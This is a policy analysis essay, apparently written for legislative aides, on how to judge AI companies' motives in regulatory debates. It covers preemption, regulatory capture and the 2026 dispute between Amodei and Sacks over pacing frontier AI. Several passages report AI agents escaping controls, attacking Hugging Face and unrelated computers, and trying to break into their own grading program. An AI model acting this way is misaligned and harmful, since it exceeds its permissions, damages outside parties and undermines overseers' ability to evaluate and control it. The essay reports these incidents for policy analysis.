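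OpenAI has also asked for a rule that would hurt it more. Lehane wants companies to notify anyone whose protected systems their models break into and materially affect during development, which would be embarrassing. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, but also quoted an expert who doubted that safety was the company's only motive. Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but does not mention that OpenAI publicly backed it only after it had passed.

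OpenAI kept two preferences throughout. It wanted a single federal standard in both 2025 and 2026, and it has not gone back to asking for licences. The federal framework it proposed in June 2026 would let a government body evaluate models but not block their release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* notes that Altman told Politico he favours a "lighter touch regulatory stance", and concludes that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they design it.

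OpenAI will probably support national reporting and audit rules for the largest developers and resist any power to hold back a release. When Congress votes, an aide can refine that prediction by checking whether OpenAI keeps Lehane's promise to support serious bills "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed".

### Anthropic's pledge and its pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that when Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023, it committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

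Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not determine from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act, and the policy's highest levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. One outside report had called the strictest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company admitted that this had not happened yet, so it was acting on a forecast.

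The innocent reading is that Anthropic discovered that keeping its pledge would make the world less safe. It could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, and says it chose not to. The strategic reading is that Anthropic gained trust from the pledge for more than two years, then dropped it before it could become a serious burden. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost. Zvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient.

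The pledge required work from Anthropic while it lasted. The company credits the policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But on either reading, a voluntary promise may not survive strong competition, even if the people who made it were sincere. Legislators should therefore not drop a requirement from a bill because a company has promised to meet it. Anthropic more or less agrees, since it says that having outside bodies oversee all frontier developers would probably be the best way to put its stricter recommendations into practice.

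At the end of August 2026, Anthropic said it had paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where models learn by trial and error. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks the same month. Pauses like these are better evidence of sincerity than speeches, because they use up time in a race that both companies say they badly want to win.

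The pauses are still only moderate evidence. Neither company stopped all development, and outsiders can't tell how much the pauses delayed its next model. A company also loses less ground by pausing when its rival pauses too, so the summer's pauses don't show whether Anthropic would stop while everyone else carried on, the situation it had worried about in February. And a company unconcerned about catastrophe might pause for commercial reasons, to fix a model that breaks into outside systems during training, because such a model is a legal risk and a bad product.

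Anthropic has at least named what would change its behaviour. Its new policy includes commitments that apply only if it is confident that other developers are also following the stricter recommendations, and that September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace. A national law that bound every frontier developer would largely meet the condition. If Congress proposed one and Anthropic lobbied to weaken it, that would count heavily against the innocent reading.

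### Meta and open weights

Meta argued for years that companies should publish their models' weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg made the case in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and was frank about Meta's interest. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

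The innocent explanation for Meta's change on publishing model weights is that more capable models are more dangerous to release. Zuckerberg gave this some support before the change, when he said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop publishing weights if its models became capable of something that made publishing them irresponsible. The strategic explanation is that Meta was spending far more on AI by 2025 and had more to gain from keeping the results to itself.

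To choose between them, an aide could ask Meta which dangerous capability led it to hold back a model. If Meta can name one, she should ask whether it thinks other developers should hold back models with the same capability. A company that kept its own best models closed for safety reasons while telling legislators that open weights posed no special risk would be applying two standards. But if Meta said that closed models were more profitable, it would not be contradicting itself, and its earlier arguments for openness would be no stronger or weaker than they were in 2024.

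### Adversarial collaboration

All of this depends on outsiders guessing at motives. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents instead work together to find out exactly where they disagree, and state in advance what evidence would persuade them. This makes it much harder for them to avoid saying what would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried it on AI risk in April and May 2023. The year before, it had run a forecasting tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity. The new study had 22 participants. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in short-term forecasting, gave a median of 0.12 per cent.

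The participants discussed each other's arguments and then looked for *cruxes*, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about the long-term risk as much as possible. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither group moved far towards the other. The researchers estimated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. An invented example shows why it is so hard to do better. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20 per cent would move to 25 if evaluators found such a system and to 15 if they didn't. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent would move to 0.5 if they found one and stay roughly where she was if they didn't. If evaluators found one, both would become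 more worried, but the gap would grow from about 20 points to 24.5.

Even wording the question precisely was difficult. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader asked whether a system only had to start new copies of itself or had to break into secure computing clusters, which would be far harder. Two people could agree that the question was the crux and still disagree in 2030 about whether the event had happened.

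The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the study's most thought-provoking results. So a good part of the dispute is about how soon things might go wrong. The study could not determine who was right about the timing, and its forecasts are now more than three years old.

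Still, the result is a reason for caution about the tests. The participants weren't trying to defeat a bill, although some of the specialists had built careers on the problem. They spent weeks considering the best arguments against their views and hardly changed their minds. So when a lobbyist hears a good rebuttal and doesn't change his mind, an aide learns very little about whether the lobbyist is sincere.

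Narrower questions should work better, such as how much delay audits cause. Illinois's required audits begin in January 2028. Before then, a developer that opposes audits and a group that supports them could agree on who will measure the delays and write down what each expects. The group might promise to support less frequent audits if the typical delay is more than three months, and the developer might promise to stop opposing audits in other states if it is less than one month. A strategic opponent could sign this and still raise a new objection in 2029, but legislators would have a signed record of the original objection.

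## Arguments against regulation that also serve commercial aims

Opponents of AI bills tend to make the same few arguments, and some companies would save money if legislators accepted them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, such as lobbying and officials moving into industry jobs, and for the narratives people used to justify them. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Seven articles described existing rules as unclear or inconsistent.

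These counts are rough. Two researchers coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. The team had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture, while the other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The innovation argument appeared in 24 per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second, and the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary news coverage.

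Coding an argument as a capture narrative does not test whether it is true. If an article quotes a chief executive calling a rule red tape, the coders record the complaint even if the rule is pointless. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. To support that advice, they would need evidence that industry's influence had made policy worse for the public. Their count is more useful as a guide to which arguments an aide should be ready to check.

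### Rules stifle innovation

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a strong case against regulation in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislators writing rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop, and that large companies have the most influence over those rules. The rules can then lock in early designs and protect the companies that made them. He thinks general law already covers most of the harm AI could do, because fraud committed with a chatbot is still illegal and judges can adapt old principles to new cases.

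Dickinson has no obvious financial stake. But he thanks participants in a fellows' meeting at the International Center for Law & Economics, which published a coalition letter against SB 1047, so an aide should ask about his ties to the center. If his argument succeeds, the developers that would have to comply with a rule profit, and so do their investors. But a large developer may also profit if the argument fails and the rule burdens its rivals more.

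Nobody can count the products that a rule prevented, but it is easier to check whether the rule cost as much as forecast. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) examined 28 regulations, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, and found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for only three. In an earlier working paper (1999), they mention an extreme case, in which regulators considered a strict limit on a toxic chemical in cattle. Forecasters expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers adapted and destroyed three.

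The forecasts were much more accurate for *unit costs*, such as the cost of removing one ton of pollution, than for total costs. For rules from the two main federal agencies in the study, unit-cost forecasts were often right, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had predicted. After a 1976 standard for coke ovens, for example, industry spent far less than expected, mainly because companies did not fully comply, and the public lost some of the protection. These findings do not by themselves show that predictions about the cost of AI laws are too high.

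Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, consistently had lower unit costs than forecast, but most proposed AI laws don't use such incentives.

The study tested forecasts by government agencies, so it provides little evidence about how far to trust forecasts by trade associations. It also left out indirect costs, including slower innovation, because nobody could measure them for a single rule. The Environmental Protection Agency paid for part of the research, and Morgenstern was on leave from a post there. The agency might have welcomed the finding that its rules cost less than expected, but probably not the finding that they removed less pollution than it had promised.

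An aide can use the study against a witness who says that regulation always costs more than governments admit, but not against Dickinson, because his main worry is the cost that the study leaves out.

California's SB 53 offers some early evidence of how regulation affects AI developers. More than a year after Governor Newsom signed it, the largest developers show no sign of serious damage. OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking valuations above a trillion dollars in 2026, and OpenAI, which had not backed the bill before it passed, asked California to strengthen the law. However, SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, and investors might have valued both companies even more highly without it. This is decent evidence that large developers can cope with disclosure rules, but almost no evidence of how they would cope with licensing.

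The EU's AI Act is harder to learn from. OpenAI stayed in Europe despite Sam Altman's threat to leave, and it signed the EU's code of practice. Birhane and colleagues complain that the European Commission accepted industry's call to "simplify" the Act before fully applying it, and that the code grew weaker with each draft. If they are right, companies' willingness to accept the weakened rules doesn't show that they could have operated under the original ones.

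An aide should also be careful with reports that companies are launching products late in Europe, or not at all. Complying may be expensive, but Birhane and colleagues cite research finding that technology companies also withhold services to pressure regulators.

The innovation argument is most convincing against rules that require advance permission or prescribe a technical method, because they could block a product nobody has thought of yet. A duty to publish a safety plan is much less likely to do that.

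### Differing state laws are unworkable

The best argument for preemption is that the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Developers usually offer the same model across the country, since training a separate version for each state would make little sense. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related case in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), warning that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time.

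Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator from Utah, is an even more useful witness because he accepts part of the argument for preemption, although he opposes most of it and would lose some power under it. Keith reports that he wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online.

The largest developers have the most to gain from preemption because states have aimed their newest safety laws at them. Small companies gain only if the state laws would have covered them.

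An aide checking the argument needs to know whether state laws conflict or only differ. If one state requires an incident report within three days and another within 15, a company can satisfy both by reporting within three. It can't satisfy both if one state requires something that another forbids. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade association CCIA, gave Keith's panel an example of a conflict. He said some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The difficulty is real, but it comes from online safety laws. The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill on frontier models, would leave state protections for minors in place, so it might not resolve the problem.

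The state laws on frontier models look much more alike. California, New York and Illinois all use a revenue threshold of $500 million, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's failed Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies above the same figure. Companies still have to spend money tracking the differences and filling in different forms, but that is far from unworkable.

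Two of CCIA's numbers make the problem look bigger than it is. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, and failed bills impose no compliance costs. Its chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. More than nine-tenths of the estimated saving therefore depends on the assumption that state laws slow AI adoption, which CCIA still needs to show.

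### A national standard, or no standard?

Supporters of preemption usually say that they want one good national law instead of 50 different ones. An aide can check whether they have offered one by comparing the state authority each federal proposal would remove with the requirements it would place on developers.

| Date | Federal move | Effect on states | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
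| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | No AI regulation for ten years | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | None |
| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | A "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of state laws | Left to Congress |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | No rules on how developers build models for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits every six months |
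| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | None |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Risk plans, incident reports and audits |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Only the less protective state laws give way | As before, with wider incident reporting and rules on AI that helps build new AI |

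In 2025, federal proposals mainly sought to remove state laws. After the Senate struck out the moratorium, Republicans tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says that an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. The executive order followed in December, and if its Justice Department task force had defeated state laws in court, nothing would have replaced them.

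A state's protections can shrink before any federal law replaces them, as happened in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a law that relies mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Colorado could have had its own reasons for wanting a lighter law.

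Members of Congress began to propose more federal regulation of AI in 2026. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. It would also require providers of "high-risk" systems to undergo audits for political discrimination. The Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft in June, went further on safety. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day under the bill.

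That was a real national standard, but it would still have removed some state protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed the three-year freeze and warned that companies would use it in court to strike down other state laws. The lawmakers have an interest in keeping their own powers, so an aide should check their warning against the bill's exceptions.

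Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act in July. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal AI regulation yet proposed. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not yet agreed to Trahan's November revision, which would make the federal rules a minimum standard. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and no version has become law.

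The White House's opposition to a Utah bill is difficult to reconcile with a desire for a strong national standard. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which died in that chamber. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, much as the FRONTIER Act would, and no national law already required this. The administration may have wanted to stop the patchwork of state laws from growing while Congress worked on a replacement, but in its own framework a month later it asked for as little burden as possible.

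To tell whether a company wants uniform rules or weak ones, an aide could ask whether it would accept a national law that matches the strongest state protections, as EPIC wants. A company that mainly wants uniformity should prefer that law to 50 different ones, while a company that mainly wants fewer duties should oppose both. A company that objects to a particular state rule can say which one and why. Asking whether a company would accept Trahan's floor is a less useful test, because states could still set different rules above it, and a company that sincerely wanted uniformity would have reason to object.

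Schruers told Keith's panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them. This is weak evidence that Schruers didn't mean what he said, because her office chose whom to quote. He could settle the matter by naming the audit and reporting duties that CCIA would accept in return for preemption.

There is a good case for replacing state laws on frontier models with a single federal law that protects people at least as well. The case for removing the state laws before passing a federal law is much weaker. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, warned that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. That is a reason for Congress to hurry, but it doesn't show that having no law in the meantime would be better.

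### Rules let China win

If an American law slows down developers in America while Chinese developers carry on, the world may face the same dangers from AI, but with China in the lead. Someone with no shares in any AI company could reasonably worry about this, especially if they think AI will decide which country has the stronger army.

Obernolte seems to be such a person. He studied AI at graduate school and made his money from video games. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting the United States to remain "the global leader in AI". But he said this in support of the FRONTIER Act, so he evidently thinks America can require audits and stay ahead. American developers profit if legislators conclude that it can't do both. Companies can also use the fear of China to support opposite policies, as Nvidia and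 Anthropic did over chip exports.

The premise to check is that a particular rule would cost America enough time to matter. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and each country produces a better model every six months. A new law then requires a one-month audit of each American model. (All these numbers are invented.)

- If developers can build the next model while auditors examine the last one, every American release comes out a month late. The lead falls to seven months and stays there.
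- If the audit also holds up work on the next model, American developers need seven months for each model and fall back another month every time. Their lead disappears after eight models, in a little under five years.

The two laws would look almost the same in a newspaper headline, so when a witness says a bill would give China the lead, an aide should ask whether the bill delays a model's release or work on its successor, and by how long.

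OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause part of their training for at least two weeks in the summer of 2026, which suggests that American companies can tolerate some delay. If a delay that short could lose the race, they took a large risk voluntarily. However, the companies could end their own pauses whenever they liked, and a law could impose delays at a worse time.

Chinese developers also face regulation. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments for many AI services that it thinks could influence public opinion. But those rules mostly govern the content these services produce, and they may do little to slow the training of more powerful models.

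Some rules could help America stay ahead of China. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their largest models against theft. A developer that lost its best model to Chinese hackers could lose its lead in a day, so someone worried about China should support that requirement even if they oppose a slow licensing system.

### Regulators should wait for better evidence

Rules written too early can fail to cover the systems they were meant for. Dean Ball, who lists positions at three think tanks, gives a good example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Several governments had defined the most advanced models by features such as the computing power used in training. Developers then produced reasoning models, which get much of their ability from further training after the initial stage. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed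 these models even though they were clearly among the most capable. Dickinson adds that agencies find it slow and legally risky to update their rules, so a bad rule can last for years.

Ball argues mainly against what he considers the wrong kind of rule, not against all government action. He thinks policing harmful uses of AI would not be enough, and he proposes private oversight that developers can choose to join.

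Companies profit from delaying a rule because they avoid its costs each year it isn't in force. They can also ask for more evidence indefinitely, as tobacco companies did. An aide should therefore ask a witness what evidence would be enough and when it is likely to arrive, because without an answer the witness is proposing to wait indefinitely.

Delaying a rule sometimes makes it cheaper. Harrington and colleagues discuss the American rule that phased out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. During the two years regulators spent writing it, companies worked hard to find substitutes, and some turned out better than the original forecast had assumed. Imposing the rule at once might have cost about as much as predicted. But those companies knew a rule was coming, and an AI developer that expects no rule has less reason to look for cheaper ways to comply.

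In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had escaped its controls and got into outside systems, as the Los Angeles Times column recounts. The incident weakens the claim that AI's dangers are too speculative for legislators to act on at all, though it doesn't prove that any particular bill would have prevented the escape.

Some laws would produce the missing evidence. Legislators can't count incidents that nobody has to report, and they can't compare safety plans that companies keep secret. Someone who sincerely wants more evidence should find it hard to oppose a law that mainly collects it, unless they think it collects the wrong information or costs too much. The draft Great American AI Act also addressed Dickinson's worry about outdated rules by having its transparency and audit requirements expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

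The waiting argument is also hard to reconcile with preemption. If nobody yet knows which rules work, it makes sense to let Utah try one approach and Illinois another. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and says a three-year ban on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". Opponents of state rules can reply that one state's experiment affects the whole country when every customer uses the same model. That objection is fair for rules that change how developers build models, but weaker for a rule that makes them publish a document.

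Companies sometimes argue that their own safety technology makes new law unnecessary. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, warn that such technology can become a way to avoid oversight. They argue that techniques such as encryption and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) can help companies place their activities outside existing privacy law. Safety tests and methods for aligning models can likewise steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

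But some of these techniques work. Suppose a company trains a model at 20 hospitals without moving any patient's records, and claims that privacy law therefore doesn't apply. The claim fails if independent experts can recover patients' details from the finished model. If they can't, the company has protected the patients whatever its motive, and regulators should take that into account. Regulators need enough access to run this test, and a company that opposes giving them that access is asking them to accept its claim untested.

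## AI companies' warnings of danger and the charge of regulatory capture

Arguments for regulation can serve commercial aims too. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, critics tend to make one of two charges. The first is that he is advertising, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. The second is that he wants rules that will shut out his rivals. People often make both charges together, but the two motives would lead to different behaviour.

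### Advertising or shutting out rivals

The marketing charge is most convincing when a warning is vivid, hard to check and well timed. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes David Sacks as complaining in May 2025 that Anthropic habitually chose "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". Anthropic also had investors to impress, because it sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. While preparing the sale it was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

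The best case for the capture charge starts with competition from cheap models. Townhall estimates that Meta's open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones and predicts that the gap will close unless the federal government keeps it open. It also reports that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025. A company in that position might gain more from a law that held back free models than from another good product.

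| | If the warnings are marketing | If they are a bid for capture | If the concern is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about its own models | Exaggerated | No clear prediction | Accurate, even when embarrassing |
| Rules it asks for | Vague, with little interest in who is exempt | Detailed, and harder on rivals | Aimed at the most dangerous models, whoever makes them |
| Slowing down alone | Only briefly and in public | Not until rivals have to slow down too | Sometimes, if it would reduce the danger |

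The first row has already been partly tested. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, also read the private version of that report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

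A company using alarm as advertising would have rounded 1.97 up, especially with a share sale coming. But sincere concern doesn't explain the understatement well either. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and a company close to its own threshold has a reason to round down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

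### Amodei's essay and Sacks's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

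Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, such as METR, and give them much the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to it within a day.

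Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall reprinted. He told the two companies to "go ahead" and slow down, since they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said they should stop pretending that they needed an approval process that would override product liability, or a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR was independent. If the companies did not slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election trick.

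### What each man stood to gain

Amodei was about to take Anthropic public, and cheaper models were catching up with Anthropic's. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but it is also the essay's strongest support for anyone who suspects a cartel. Altman had an extra reason to agree, because new rules for the whole industry would draw attention away from OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack.

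Sacks and his firm held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI when he worked at the White House. If he still has similar investments, he gains when start-ups face few rules and can buy better models every few months. His proposed remedy would also suit an investor in companies trying to catch up, because the leaders would slow down and nobody else would have to.

An aide who considered only these interests would expect Amodei to ask for protection from lawsuits, friendly evaluators, and rules that bind the companies trying to catch up with his. She would expect Sacks to oppose any approval process. Sacks did, but she would have to look at the details of what Amodei asked for to know whether he also acted as she expected.

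### The premises and the summer's incidents

In its strongest form, Amodei's argument has six premises:

1. AI is speeding up AI research (a claim about present facts).
2. AI agents have attacked systems that nobody asked them to attack (a claim about past facts).
3. More capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months (a forecast).
4. Developers would use the extra time to make their models safer (a forecast).
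5. No company can gain enough time by slowing down alone (a forecast).
6. The added safety is worth slower progress (a value judgement).

The second premise has the best support. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to invent a break-in to its own systems, and OpenAI had strong reason to hope its agents were not responsible.

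METR then investigated and, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves for the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

Government officials provided separate evidence that the models were powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The New Indian Express reported that the president these officials worked for had called fear of AI a "hoax", so they were unlikely to exaggerate the danger to help Amodei. But the administration gave little public explanation,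 and a model that is good at hacking won't necessarily attack anyone unprompted.

None of this establishes the third premise. Amodei conceded that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He forecast that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An aide has only his word for the timing, and his word should barely change her estimate.

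Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, raises the possibility that the incidents resulted from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". If developers ran dangerous tests on badly isolated computers, Congress could require better isolation without slowing anyone's research. Anthropic once preferred this explanation too, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin says Anthropic told Congress that its own models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that claim. The original explanation is further evidence against the marketing charge, since an advertiser would have made the break-ins sound as impressive as possible.

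METR's November assessment supports the first premise. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for much of the speedup. Zvi gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the estimate is far from exact.

Some evidence supports the fourth premise. By 30 November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show whether its models became safer.

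### Who would be covered

Sacks complained that the evaluators would "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". In his September essay, Amodei called for regulation of "all US frontier AI companies", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. At the end of November, he set out principles for a law in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would apply to companies at or near the frontier and exempt smaller companies.

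In an exchange on X, Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. Its preferred form of pacing would restrain "the very best models" and leave alone the companies that are catching up. If a bill did this, Sacks's complaint would be wrong.

Whether the rule would hurt or protect Anthropic depends on which companies count as "near" the frontier. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Suppose this delays the leaders' next models by two to three months, and Meta is four months behind. Exempting Meta would hurt Anthropic by shrinking that gap to one or two months. If Meta counts as near the frontier and has to wait too, the gap would stay at four months, which would protect Anthropic.

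An exemption may help the followers less than this arithmetic suggests, because they learn from the leaders and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely.

The waiting period could also seriously hurt developers of open-weight models. Anthropic can keep a new model away from its own researchers for 90 days, but a company that publishes its model can't stop strangers from using it to build another. If the law held publishers responsible for that, they would have to delay each covered model's release until its waiting period ended, or stop publishing such models. A person might support this rule out of sincere worry about AI building AI or out of a wish to get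 rid of free competitors.

### Liability, state law and antitrust

Townhall had noticed that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). So the charge that he wants an approval process to replace liability doesn't fit his published position.

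The rule could still be stricter. Amodei described companies as responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under strict liability, which American courts apply to some defective products, a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful. Anyone who thinks AI companies should pay for every harm their models cause is asking for more than Amodei offered. Sacks praised the pressure that liability puts on developers, so it would be fair to ask him whether he would support strict liability.

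Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. This is harder to reconcile with the draft bill Anthropic had given Congress, which had leaked some weeks earlier. Zvi describes the bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He says it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that it also set an "enormously high bar" before the government could block a model. Draft bills are usually a better guide to what a company wants than its chief executive's essays, but this essay came later, and Anthropic may have changed its position after the criticism.

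Both men have a point about antitrust. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell form a cartel, and two companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are doing something similar, even if their reasons are good. Amodei knew this, and wrote that it would help if the government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "agree not to build" superintelligence without anyone's permission. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Sacks was therefore recommending the kind of private agreement that he called a cartel in the same post. His advice would have been more defensible if he had told each company to slow down separately, which is legal.

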